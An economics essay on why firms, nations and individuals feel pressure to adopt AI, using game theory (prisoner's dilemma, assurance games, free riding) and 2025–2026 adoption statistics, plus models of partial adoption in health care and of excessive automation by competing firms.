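# Why nations, firms and individuals feel compelled to adopt AI, and whether the pressure can be resisted

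## The claim that everyone will have to adopt AI, and the terms needed to test it

Adopting artificial intelligence (AI) means using it regularly in work, study, administration or war. Firms, governments and individuals often say they must adopt AI because a competitor, a rival state or a classmate already uses it. Many writers conclude from this that refusal is futile, and some add that laws meant to slow AI will fail for the same reason. Economists and political scientists were studying choices whose results for each party depend on what others choose long before AI became useful, and their work offers a way to test the conclusion.

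### Suleyman's argument

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now heads Microsoft AI, made the argument in *The Coming Wave* (2023), a bestseller he wrote with the journalist Michael Bhaskar. The book covers AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, and its central term is containment. In *From the Page*, an excerpt from the book, Suleyman (2025) defines this as the ability to control, limit and, if necessary, shut down a technology at any stage of its development or deployment.

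Suleyman expects strong forces to work against containment. Wally Boston's *The Coming Wave*, a summary of Suleyman's book, lists them as geopolitical competition, financial reward and an open, distributed culture of research. The SuperSummary study guide adds national pride, the wish to solve global problems and ego, all from a chapter titled "Unstoppable Incentives". Suleyman (2023), in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, concluded that given such incentives containment "is not, on the face of it, possible", but wrote in the next sentence that it "must be possible".

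Suleyman considers regulation essential but insufficient. He argues that law does not stop determined wrongdoers or accidents, and does not replace the financial incentives. Above all, it does not remove the strategic pressure on nations. Every nation wants to be at the technological frontier, for pride and security, but also wants to restrain the technologies developed there. He gives the example of China, which regulates civilian AI more strictly than Western countries do but, according to Western defence officials he cites, accepts no meaningful limits on national security uses. Yet he also lists conditions that make a technology easier to contain, including a single narrow purpose, a safe substitute and scarce inputs such as advanced chips. These conditions leave more room for choice than the chapter title suggests, and more than the start-up Mechanize allows in its essay on the inevitability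 of full automation.

Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs, who reviewed the book in *Issues in Science and Technology* ("AI's Wave", 2024), found the warning sincere and informative but the whole unsatisfying. They wrote that professional historians of technology would call the wave metaphor simplistic, and they judged many of the remedies "deeply naive and unrealistic". They objected in particular to the proposal for an Apollo programme on AI safety, because landing a man on the moon was a daunting task with a clear end, whereas an international safety programme would resemble the effort to end poverty. They also doubted that any existing state or international body could detect and prevent dangerous development. Their criticism of the metaphor weakens the case for inevitability, while their criticism of the remedies weakens the case for a cure. The first matters more here because nobody in the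 path of a wave has any part in making it, whereas every driver on Suleyman's list works through people who make decisions, and the pressure on them can differ in kind from one case to the next.

### Three claims in one

To say that everyone will have to adopt AI is to make up to three claims at once:

- AI will spread widely.
- Actors will adopt it even where they would prefer that nobody did.
- No rule can hold against this.

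Sales figures and user surveys can support the claim that AI will spread, but they cannot show why people adopt it. A review of Suleyman's book that the Genetic Literacy Project reposted argues that nobody is forcing these technologies on us and that we take them up willingly because they promise wealth and perhaps cures. If so, AI could reach every office in the world without anyone feeling compelled to adopt it. Wide use also does not rule out an effective ban. Refrigerators were in wide use when governments got rid of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) inside them, partly because, as Suleyman notes, cheaper and safer alternatives existed.

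People who adopt AI while wishing that nobody had it stand to gain from a rule that binds everybody, so they have a reason to vote for one. Evidence of such reluctant adoption therefore does not show that rules will fail, and it may suggest the opposite. Whether a rule would hold depends on who can enforce it, whether breaches are visible and whether the activity can move beyond its reach. The claim that no rule can ever hold amounts to technological determinism, the view that forces beyond human choice control which technologies arise and spread. Walden Bello, writing for Foreign Policy In Focus, found Suleyman "overly deterministic" for this reason and argued that controls on profit would make containment far easier. Bello offers no evidence on how well such controls would work, but he is right that law shapes profit, one of the drivers Suleyman treats as given.

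Adopting AI, as a hospital does when it buys a transcription tool, differs from frontier development, which is the building of AI systems more capable than any that exist. Two of Suleyman's drivers, open research and national prestige, act mainly on those who build AI. If frontier development halted, offices could keep using the systems they already have, and a ban on AI in examination halls would not slow the laboratories. Few organisations can build at the frontier, while there are millions of potential adopters, and the theory of collective action gives different predictions for small and large groups.

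### Reasons to adopt

An actor may adopt AI because it benefits from doing so whatever others do, and may harm no one by adopting it. *The partial adoption trap* (2026), a study of AI in health care, describes tools that improve one specific clinical task for the clinician who uses them. A doctor who finishes her notes faster with such a tool has a reason to keep it even if no colleague ever adopts one, and her choice leaves her colleagues no worse off. Adopters would see the wide adoption of such tools as progress.

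Adopting AI can also benefit the adopter whatever others do, while harming those others. The harm is an externality, an effect, good or bad, that falls on someone other than the one who decides to act. A company that uses AI to cut its costs and take customers from a competitor makes a real gain, but part of that gain is the competitor's loss.

Finally, adoption is sometimes worthwhile only because others have adopted, and the actor takes up AI to avoid falling behind. This is purely defensive adoption. The harmful case also involves a defensive motive, since the neighbour who loses customers will want AI too. But in that case the first actor would adopt even if everyone else held back, so appeals to mutual restraint conflict with its interest. Such appeals may succeed with a purely defensive adopter, which would hold back if everyone else did.

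### Two small games

Two tables show the difference exactly. In each, firms A and B decide once, separately, whether to adopt AI. The first number in a cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B refrains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A adopts** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B refrains, A gets 4 points by adopting and 3 by refraining. If B adopts, A gets 2 by adopting and 1 by refraining. Adopting is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning its best choice whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both firms adopt and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had refrained. Each firm's decision to adopt raises its own payoff by one point and lowers the other's by two.

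Suppose the firms meet beforehand and promise to refrain. Let p be the probability A assigns to B keeping its word. Refraining is then worth 1 + 2p to A, and adopting is worth 2 + 2p. Adopting is worth one point more at every value of p, so A does best to adopt however much it trusts B. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a model of competing firms that automate work, likewise finds that once the number of firms passes a threshold, automating is best for each firm whatever the others do, and no non-binding agreement can restore the better outcome. An enforceable rule works because it changes the payoffs. A penalty of 1.5 points on any adopter reduces the payoffs for adopting from 4 to 2.5 and from 2 to 0.5, so refraining becomes the better choice whatever the other firm does.

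**Assurance game**

| | B refrains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A adopts** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A prefers to refrain if B refrains (a payoff of 4 rather than 3) and to adopt if B adopts (2 rather than 1). Joint restraint and joint adoption are both stable, and both firms prefer joint restraint. If A thinks B will refrain with probability p, refraining is worth 1 + 3p to A and adopting is worth 2 + p, so A does better by refraining when p exceeds one half. Talking can raise p, and may be enough to bring about joint restraint. A conditional commitment, a promise to hold back as long as named others do, suits this game because each side wants to keep its promise while the others keep theirs.

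Talk can still fail, because a firm that secretly intends to adopt also wants its rival to believe a promise of restraint. It gets 3 if the rival refrains and only 2 if the rival adopts. This makes verification, an outside check that a party keeps an agreement, valuable. Both tables also describe a single encounter, and rivals who expect to meet again can sometimes sustain restraint even with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma.

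Research on AI makes a similar distinction. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021), a summary of Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum's review of that literature, separates coordination problems, where individual and collective interests mostly align, from competitive races, where they diverge. Agreement is easier to reach on coordination problems, such as choosing common platforms.

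### Many actors

Real decisions about AI rarely involve only two parties. The economist Thomas Schelling (1973) analysed choices made by many people in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, starting from ice hockey. He quotes a 1969 *Newsweek* report published just after the Boston player Teddy Green suffered a brain injury from a stick. One player told the magazine that it was foolish to skate without a helmet, but that he did so "because the other guys don't" wear them, and that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. Another, Don Awrey, said he would wear a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling notes that Boston television viewers knew he did not. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), hockey players who vote by secret ballot almost always favour a rule that requires helmets.

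A hockey player who goes without a helmet is in the same position as an AI adopter. Many players believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. A player who wants the advantage of going without one, whatever the others wear, is in a prisoner's dilemma, while a player who goes without one only to match the others is in an assurance game. Vanity was also a reason. Schelling observed that compulsion can change what a choice means. A player who chooses to wear a helmet may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball batter timid for wearing the one his league requires.

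In Schelling's model each person picks one of two options, and the payoff depends only on how many others pick each. The two tables extend naturally to 101 firms, so that each firm faces 100 others, with payoffs that change in a straight line as more of the others hold back. (The numbers are illustrative; Schelling allowed for curves of many shapes.)

| Others who refrain | Dilemma: refrain | Dilemma: adopt | Assurance: refrain | Assurance: adopt |
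|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 50 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

In the dilemma, adopting beats refraining by one point in every row, but restraint by part of the group can still be worthwhile. Schelling used k for the size of the smallest coalition whose members do better by refraining than they would if everyone adopted. Here k is 52, because 52 firms that refrain get 2.02 each, just above the 2 they would get under universal adoption. The 49 firms outside the coalition get 3.04 each. Any one member would do better by leaving, so the coalition needs some way to hold its members.

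In the assurance game, once a coalition of 52 of the 101 firms, just over half, holds back from adopting AI, no member gains by leaving and every outsider gains by joining, so restraint spreads without coercion. But if all 101 have already adopted, none will stop alone, and each may wait for the others indefinitely. A coalition of 35 already does slightly better than under universal adoption, but it must discipline its members until it grows.

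An assurance game can become a prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs, when a common authority covers only some of the firms and the rest adopt regardless. If the authority covers 41 firms and all of them refrain, each earns 2.2, more than the 2 it would earn if every firm adopted. But a single covered firm that adopts earns 2.4, so the group needs enforcement. If the authority covers only 21 firms, each earns just 1.6 when all of them refrain, and no rule is worth having. Schelling made the same point by shrinking the whole population, which is equivalent when only the number of restrained actors matters. A country or an alliance considering whether restraining AI would leave it worse off therefore has to ask how much of the relevant competition its rules would cover.

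When the decision to adopt AI depends on what others do, that can hold adoption back as well as drive it. *The partial adoption trap* contrasts tools for a single task with AI that reorganises whole pathways of care. The benefits of the second kind appear only once enough clinicians have changed how they work. Here too each person waits for the others, but in this case they want adoption to happen.

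### Free riding

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act for their common interest unless someone coerces them or rewards each contributor separately. He argued that this holds even when they all agree on the goal and the method. Each would rather benefit while others contribute, which is called free riding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes this as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. It gives the example of people passing laws that force them all to pollute the air less, because each would otherwise leave the effort to others.

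The problem arises twice for AI. Firms or students who want less of it may each rely on others to hold back, and may also rely on others to campaign for a rule. Olson partly exempted small groups, whose members often contribute something, though usually less than would be best for the group. By that reasoning, the few frontier developers are more likely to restrain themselves voluntarily than the millions of adopters are, but still unlikely to do so if their payoffs resemble those in the first table.

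Later evidence is more favourable to cooperation than Olson's theory. The political economist Elinor Ostrom, who spent decades studying how people manage shared resources, reports in *Analyzing Collective Action* (2009) that repeated evidence has not supported the early theoretical predictions about such dilemmas. The model in her earlier paper, *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* (2000), includes "conditional cooperators", who contribute if others do, and "willing punishers" alongside purely selfish people. Small changes in what people value can also make cooperation stable. Suppose the owners of both firms in the prisoner's dilemma would feel betraying a faithful partner as a loss of two points. The payoff for adopting alone then falls from 4 to 2, so joint restraint, worth 3, becomes stable. The firms are now playing an assurance game, in which a credible promise can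 work.

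## Why firms adopt AI, and how far they have gone

A firm that buys AI for its own gain looks the same from outside as one that buys it only because its rivals have. Telling them apart requires looking at what pushes firms towards AI, what gives them reason to wait, and what they have gained from it so far.

### Lower costs and other firms' customers

The most obvious motive is to save money. In PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* (2026), a survey of small and medium-sized businesses, frequent users of AI estimated that using it instead of outside help saves them the equivalent of 16% of revenue. They also estimated that they lose 7% of revenue because their own customers now use AI instead of their services. The bookkeeper or copywriter a firm no longer pays is often a small business too, so firms that save this way also reduce one another's sales.

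Lower costs let a firm undercut slower rivals and take their customers, but the evidence that this is happening is weaker. In the same survey, 68% of frequent users reported that revenue grew in 2025, against 37% of businesses that use AI rarely or never. Customers may be moving to the adopters, or growing firms may simply have more money and more work to give to AI. PYMNTS warns that its figures do not establish a cause. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked small firms that use AI about losing it, 75% said that limits on access would hurt their bottom line, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). The published figure does not separate the effect of losing AI alone from that of losing it together with every competitor.

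### The gain from moving first

In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985), Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole model when two identical firms will adopt a technology whose price falls over time. Each firm can adopt only once. The first to adopt earns more, and the other earns less, until the second adopts too. Each firm immediately sees what the other has done.

A numerical example shows how the race works. Suppose two firms each earn 10 a year with the old technology. If only one adopts the new technology, it earns 22 a year and its rival earns 9. Once both have adopted, they earn 14 each. The price of adopting is 100 in year 0, falls to 20 by year 5 and is 16 from year 6 on. A firm that has fallen behind does best to adopt in year 5, because waiting another year would save it only 4 on the price and lose it 5 in earnings. The totals below cover ten years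 and ignore interest.

| Year of first adoption | Price in that year | Total for the first firm | Total for the second firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 95 |
| 1 | 70 | 98 | 96 |
| 2 | 50 | 106 | 97 |
| 3 | 36 | 108 | 98 |
| 4 | 27 | 105 | 99 |

A firm with no fear of its rival would move in year 3 and earn 108. But the rival would rather move in year 2, for 106, than come second in year 3, for 98. Foreseeing this, the firm would rather move in year 1, for 98, than come second in year 2, for 97. Nobody moves in year 0, since the leader would then get only 80. The first adoption therefore happens in year 1, two years earlier than the leader would have liked, and the totals are 98 and 96. (The example leaves out ties, in which both move in the same year.) The fear of coming second removes nearly all the advantage of coming first, which is the "rent equalization" in the paper's title.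 If both firms had kept the old technology, each would have earned 100, but this would not last, because either could adopt in year 3 and earn 108.

Fudenberg and Tirole also found conditions under which firms wait. If a rival would follow so quickly that a lead is worth less than joint delay, both firms can hold off until a late date and then adopt together. This could apply to AI because vendors sell the same models to every firm on the same day, so a lead based on a subscription lasts only about as long as a competitor takes to subscribe. The race in the table is more plausible when the lead depends on custom systems, retrained staff or private data, because it could then last for years.

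### Boards, imitation and software suppliers

The model assumes that firms know what the technology is worth. With AI they mostly do not, so another kind of pressure can influence their decisions. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, suggests that senior leaders may now face pressure to report AI use as an efficiency initiative. Leaders can pass this pressure down to employees as a target. For example, He et al. (2026) studied 802 software developers working under a mandate to double their output.

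*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) offers an explanation of why managers go along with such fashions. In its model, a manager cares about her reputation, and the market judges her less harshly for a mistake that everybody made than for one she made alone, so copying others is safer for her even when her own information points the other way. It is hard to say how much AI spending comes from this kind of investor pressure, and the returns so far would not explain investors' enthusiasm. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, found that profit margins and revenue per worker were rising at the seven largest technology companies but flat at the other 493 firms in the S&P 500 (reported in Orrell, 2026, *The Daily Scrape*).

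Firms may also copy one another for sensible reasons. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch (1992), describes how this can go wrong. Suppose that a tool is worthless, and that each firm runs a private trial which gives the right answer 60% of the time. The first two firms both get the wrong answer, a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4), and adopt the tool. The third firm's trial is discouraging, but the two adoptions outweigh that one result, so it adopts as well. It would have adopted whatever its trial showed, so the fourth firm learns nothing from its choice and is in the same position, as is every later firm. No firm in this chain has lost customers by refusing. One reliable public test of the tool could stop the spread, whereas better information about the technology would change nothing in a prisoner's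 dilemma.

Some firms adopt AI with hardly any decision, because suppliers add it to software the firms already use and refusing it takes effort. *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (The Tribune, 2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of alumni of the bank's training programme for small businesses. Among those who used AI, 54% used AI features inside software such as QuickBooks or Microsoft 365.

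### Reasons to wait

AI prices are falling fast. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that the average price of processing a million tokens (the fragments of text by which vendors charge) fell by 21% between September and October 2026, according to data from the payments company Ramp, which tracks spending by more than 85,000 US businesses. A firm that can afford to wait will pay less for the same work, but bills can still rise as use grows. FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* (2026), which describes a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, notes that operating costs constrain AI use at several companies, although most organisations plan to invest more.

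The subscription is often the smaller part of the expense of adopting AI. *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that AI systems rarely work off the shelf outside software development. An industrial company may need its own combination of software, hardware and organisational change. Shiva Goel and Matt Pearl conclude that markets alone will adopt too little AI, and they want government to help. Their worry is the opposite of Suleyman's, and it is hard to hold both views about the same firms at once.

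Legal risk is another reason for caution. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) examines why organisations abandon AI systems or never build them, drawing on a literature review, an incident database and a survey of practitioners. The reasons included liability and data protection, along with cost, missing expertise, weak support from leaders and systems that do not fit existing processes. Academic work concentrates on ethical objections, but these were only some of the reasons. The study is about building AI systems, but firms that buy them face several of the same problems. In the Chamber of Commerce survey, six in ten small businesses worried about litigation and compliance costs from differing state laws on privacy and AI, though the Chamber has an interest in that finding. Holding back can also bring in business. In the PYMNTS survey, 23% of businesses said they had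 gained customers who specifically want a person to do the work, and 14% now earn money by repairing what AI has produced.

Finally, the returns may arrive late. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, 2021) explains why. A company that adopts a broadly useful technology has to retrain people and redesign its work. The hours it spends on this count as input, but the better organisation that results does not count as output, so measured productivity dips. Later the reorganisation increases output, and because the accounts never recorded it as an investment, measured productivity rises. Electricity is the usual precedent. Drawing on the economist Paul David's work, the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа recounts in *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026) that factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the old layout. Productivity jumped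 only in the 1920s, some four decades after electrification began, when they redesigned their factories. A manager could conclude from this that it is better to start early, because the reorganisation takes years, or to wait and copy the layout that works after others have made the mistakes.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks and asks whether they used AI in the previous two. The original question covered only AI used in producing goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share of firms answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau widened the question to any business function, which raised the measured rate to about 18%, so the two series cannot be joined. On the wider question, the share was 17.3% in mid-November 2025, 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6%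 in early October, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the Census results by the consultancy Kent Applied.

The Bureau then changed the question again, after an executive order required federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found the new term in the questionnaire from 19 October. The next two readings were 24.2% and 25.0%. In the first of these surveys, the share of firms answering that they did not know rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, but according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise.

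AI use has grown steadily, at about the pace firms expected. TechInformed (2026) describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared firms' forecasts with what they did six months later. In 2023 firms expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter, and it grew by 14%. In late 2025 just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and in the second quarter of 2026 just over 21% did. If fear of rivals were suddenly forcing firms to adopt AI, use should have grown well beyond their forecasts.

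Other counts give far higher figures, chiefly because they count different things. In an economy of 99 firms with ten employees each and one firm with 990, if only the large firm uses AI, adoption is 1% by firm but 50% by employment. If only a tenth of that firm's staff use the tool, adoption is 5% by worker. US employment is also concentrated in large firms. According to Allen, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms but about 27% of employment, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and 56% of employment.

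Large firms are also the most likely to use AI. Willison averaged six Census surveys up to early October 2026 and found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used it, compared with 21% to 24% in every size class below 50. The pattern holds abroad. *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ on figures from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), puts AI use in member countries in 2025 at 20.3% of all firms and 52.1% of large ones.

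McKinsey's survey leans towards big companies. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that it reached 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, 36% of whom work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% of respondents from these large organisations were scaling up AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, up from 27% the year before. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%, so competition from large adopters had not yet drawn more of them into using agents at scale.

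The table compares the main counts. Its employment-weighted Census figure comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), a study by Census researchers and others.

| What the figure counts | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms that used AI in the last two weeks | 18% | December 2025 | Allen |
| The same question, weighted by employment | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
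| US workers who use generative AI at work | 41% | November 2025 | Allen |
| US workers who used it daily in the last week | 12% | November 2025 | Allen |
| US workforce at firms whose executives report AI use | 78% | November 2025 | Allen |
| Ramp customers that paid for AI that month | 55.9% | September 2026 | Benaich |
| McKinsey respondents whose organisation uses AI regularly | nearly 90% | May to June 2026 | Benaich |

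None of these figures is wrong, but each is easy to misuse. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, states that more than half of all businesses pay for AI, but Ramp's data cover only the companies in its own sample. The Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 alumni found 86% using AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. An owner who hears 86% rather than 23% will feel late, so the choice of statistic can itself add to the pressure to imitate. The Census figure is the best available count of firms, but only about 10% of businesses answered during the months that Bonney and colleagues studied, and those that answer may differ from those that do not.

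### From use to output

Most adopters use AI lightly. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of US firms with AI use it in only one to three business functions, most often sales and marketing. Inc. Russia reports that in October 2026 the median business in Ramp's sample spent $16.32 per employee per month on AI, while the median among the top 1% of spenders was about $10,200. Technology companies, financial firms and venture-funded start-ups make up much of that top 1%. Ramp's chief economist estimates that the group accounts for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from Ramp's customers.

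Effects on output are correspondingly modest. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. In the March version, 69% of firms used AI, but 89% of executives reported no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported none on employment. They expected productivity to rise by 1.4% over the next three years. The October revision, which Orrell summarises, raised the share of firms using AI to 78% and estimated that AI had so far added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth, with 0.6 points a year expected. Benaich notes that 37% of respondents to McKinsey's survey credited AI with some positive effect on earnings before interest and taxes. This was their own judgement, with no comparison to what earnings would have been without AI.

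AI should show results first in software, since engineering departments account for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a purpose. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. The MIT Sloan School of Management reported in September 2026 that downloads did not rise to match. If review, testing and decisions about what to build do not speed up along with coding, the extra code waits, and even a release earns nothing until someone wants it. A company that orders its developers to double their output will therefore see coding activity rise long before it learns whether customers noticed.

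### What missing profits say about the motive

Defensive adoption should produce little measurable profit. When a firm and its competitors all pay for AI, their customers get lower prices or faster service, and the firms' margins stay the same or fall. Surveys of whether AI has raised profits will miss the losses that firms avoided by adopting it. Flat margins outside the big technology companies are therefore what we would expect if firms are adopting AI to keep up with one another.

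They are also what one would expect if the gains had yet to arrive, if firms had bought something of little use because other firms had, or if employees kept the saved time for themselves. The explanation with the strongest evidence is that most firms use AI very little. Curiosity, without any compulsion, is enough to explain spending $16 per employee a month. The top 1% of spenders are committing serious money, and for them the race to be first and the expectations of investors are more plausible motives.

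The firms that refuse AI offer a better test, because they should be visibly failing if no company can do without it. In the Census survey for early October 2026, almost four years after the launch of ChatGPT, 65.8% of US employers said they had not used AI in the previous two weeks. In the PYMNTS survey, 21% of businesses that use AI rarely or never reported falling revenue in 2025, against about 9% of frequent users. This difference fits the argument that firms are compelled to adopt AI, but nearly four in five of the businesses that rarely or never use it did not report falling revenue, and a struggling business may lack the money or time to adopt anything. Firms' own explanations are weak evidence, since the Bureau of Economic Analysis paper found that early adopters' stated reasons did not consistently match later results in their industries. The pressure so far looks strong for a small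 group of heavy spenders and weak for most of the rest. That could change if the heavy spenders' investments succeed and they begin to take customers from the others.

### Partial adoption in health care

Pressure can also lead firms to adopt AI but stop short of the use that would benefit them. According to Kent Applied, 27.6% of US health care and social assistance businesses were using AI in early October 2026, three percentage points above the national figure. The model in *The partial adoption trap*, by Ari Ercole of the University of Cambridge, shows how adoption can fail despite a figure like this.

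Ercole argues that doctors can reject an AI tool, use it for their own convenience, or reorganise their work around it. His main example is software that transcribes consultations. A doctor can use the time it saves to see more patients only if her booking system, administrative staff and colleagues change too.

Invented payoffs that fit his assumptions can illustrate the trap. A doctor who rejects AI gets 0. One who uses it partially gains 3 and loses 1, for a net payoff of 2 whatever the others do. One who uses it fully gains 2 privately and loses 5 to disruption, but also receives a share of the gains to the whole system, worth up to 8 once enough colleagues take part. Full use therefore gives her −3 if she commits alone and 5 if everyone does. It is better than partial use only when her share exceeds 5.

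In the model, doctors copy colleagues who are doing well. They therefore move from rejecting AI to using it partially, which benefits them from the start, and go no further. Every doctor has then adopted AI, so the usual measure of adoption is 100%, but each gets a payoff of 2 instead of 5. If a partial user contributes a fifth as much as a full user to changing the system, effective adoption is 20%.

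Distrust further discourages full use, because the hospital decides how to share the gains after the doctors have done the work, and larger gains tempt it to keep more. If doctors expect a share of 4 instead of 8, full use is worth at most 1 to them, and no doctor will choose it even if all the others do. Ercole proposes fixing the shares by contract beforehand and having whole clinical teams adopt together. Subsidies for individual users would mostly increase partial use.

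The doctors in the model work for one public health system, so the trap does not require a lack of ambition or laws against AI, and more eagerness to copy successful colleagues would deepen it. Ercole suggests that the same logic applies wherever AI brings benefits only after many people change how they work together. That would fit the many US firms that use AI in one to three functions. However, he has not calibrated the model to data, and firms that have just begun using AI would also use it lightly.

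## How firms can automate more than is good for any of them

Unlike the doctors in Ercole's model, who use less AI than would be good for them, competing firms can automate so much work that they damage the market they all sell to. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas derive this result from the fact that laid-off workers are also customers. They mention the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year. If they did, each would save on wages, but all of them would be selling to people with less to spend. In the model, firms automate too much even though every one of them can foresee this.

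### Savings and lost sales

The model has one industry with N ≥ 2 identical firms. People do all the work at first. Each firm then decides, once and at the same time as its rivals, what share α of its tasks to give to AI. A worker costs the wage w per task and AI costs c, so each automated task saves s = w − c. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, so integrating AI gets harder as they go on. At a share α, integrating the next task costs kα, where k measures how steeply this cost rises.

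Each automated task also puts one worker out of a job. Displaced workers recover a share η of their lost wage w through new jobs, benefits or other sources. They would have spent a share λ of the wages they don't recover on the industry's products, so each automated task costs the industry ℓ = λ(1 − η)w in sales. In the basic version of the model, owners spend none of their profits on these products. The N firms all charge the same price and sell the same quantity, so they share the lost sales equally. A firm that automates a task therefore loses only ℓ/N in sales from that decision, and its rivals lose the rest.

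A firm goes on automating until the saving on the next task no longer exceeds its own share of the lost sales plus the cost of integration. That happens when s = ℓ/N + kα, so each firm chooses

α = (s − ℓ/N)/k.

A single manager who ran all N firms for the highest total profit would count the whole loss, ℓ, and would stop earlier, at

α = (s − ℓ)/k.

The difference between the two is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k. Rivals' choices do not appear in the first formula because their layoffs reduce a firm's sales by the same amount whatever the firm does, so they do not change its best choice.

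The formulas need limits because the share of tasks a firm automates must be between zero and one. All three hold when s is between ℓ and k + ℓ/N. If s is no greater than ℓ/N, no firm automates. If s is between ℓ/N and ℓ, firms automate even though their joint profit would be highest if none did. Once s reaches k + ℓ/N, they automate every task. Once it reaches k + ℓ, full automation also maximizes their joint profit, so the gap disappears.

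### Seven firms

Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the model with seven firms, an AI cost of 0.3, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3 and k = 1. With the wage set at 1, automating a task saves a firm 0.7 (s) and costs the industry 0.35 in sales (ℓ), of which the firm itself loses 0.05. The table gives results per task-position, or each task a firm had at the start. If all firms automate the same share α, each gains (s − ℓ)α − kα²/2 over no automation.

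| | Share of tasks automated | Each firm's gain | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| Highest joint profit | 35% | 0.061 | 0.755 |
| Firms choose separately | 65% | 0.016 | 0.545 |

Suppose the seven firms have agreed to automate no more than 35%. If one firm secretly automates 65%, its gain rises from 0.061 to 0.106, while the gain for each of the other six falls to 0.046. If one firm keeps to 35% while the other six automate 65%, it ends up 0.029 worse off than if no firm had automated.

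The gap grows with the number of competitors because each firm bears a smaller share of the lost sales. A monopolist bears the whole loss and stops at 35%. Two firms would each automate about 53%, and a very large number would each automate 70%, twice the share that maximises joint profit. Competition therefore adds to the damage here, although economists usually expect it to push firms towards serving the public better.

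The 35% automation level is best only for the owners. Workers lose about a quarter of their income even at that level, and in the model a planner who weighted profits twice as heavily as wages would allow no automation.

### Automation without friction

If AI is equally easy to fit into every task, k is zero and nothing limits how much a firm automates. Automating all of its tasks is then the firm's dominant strategy whenever automating a task saves more than the firm's share of the lost sales. This does not always leave firms worse off. With the values above, automating each task saves 0.7 against a total loss of 0.35, so all seven firms gain by replacing all their workers.

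A prisoner's dilemma arises only if the loss to the industry is larger than the saving. Suppose AI costs 0.8 per task instead of 0.3. The saving is then 0.2, still more than the firm's own share of 0.05 but less than the total loss of 0.35. One firm's payoffs per task-position, compared with no automation, are:

| | The other six keep their workers | The other six automate |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps its workers** | 0 | −0.30 |
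| **Firm automates** | 0.15 | −0.15 |

In both columns, a firm does better by 0.15 if it automates, yet each of the seven firms loses 0.15 when they all do. With these spending habits, the strict dilemma arises only if the AI system costs more than 65% of what the worker it replaces costs. The dilemma is therefore a danger of mediocre AI, and an industry would escape it if AI prices fell far enough. In the version with integration costs, falling prices would not close the gap between how much firms automate when each decides separately and how much would be best for them jointly, because a larger saving raises both amounts equally.

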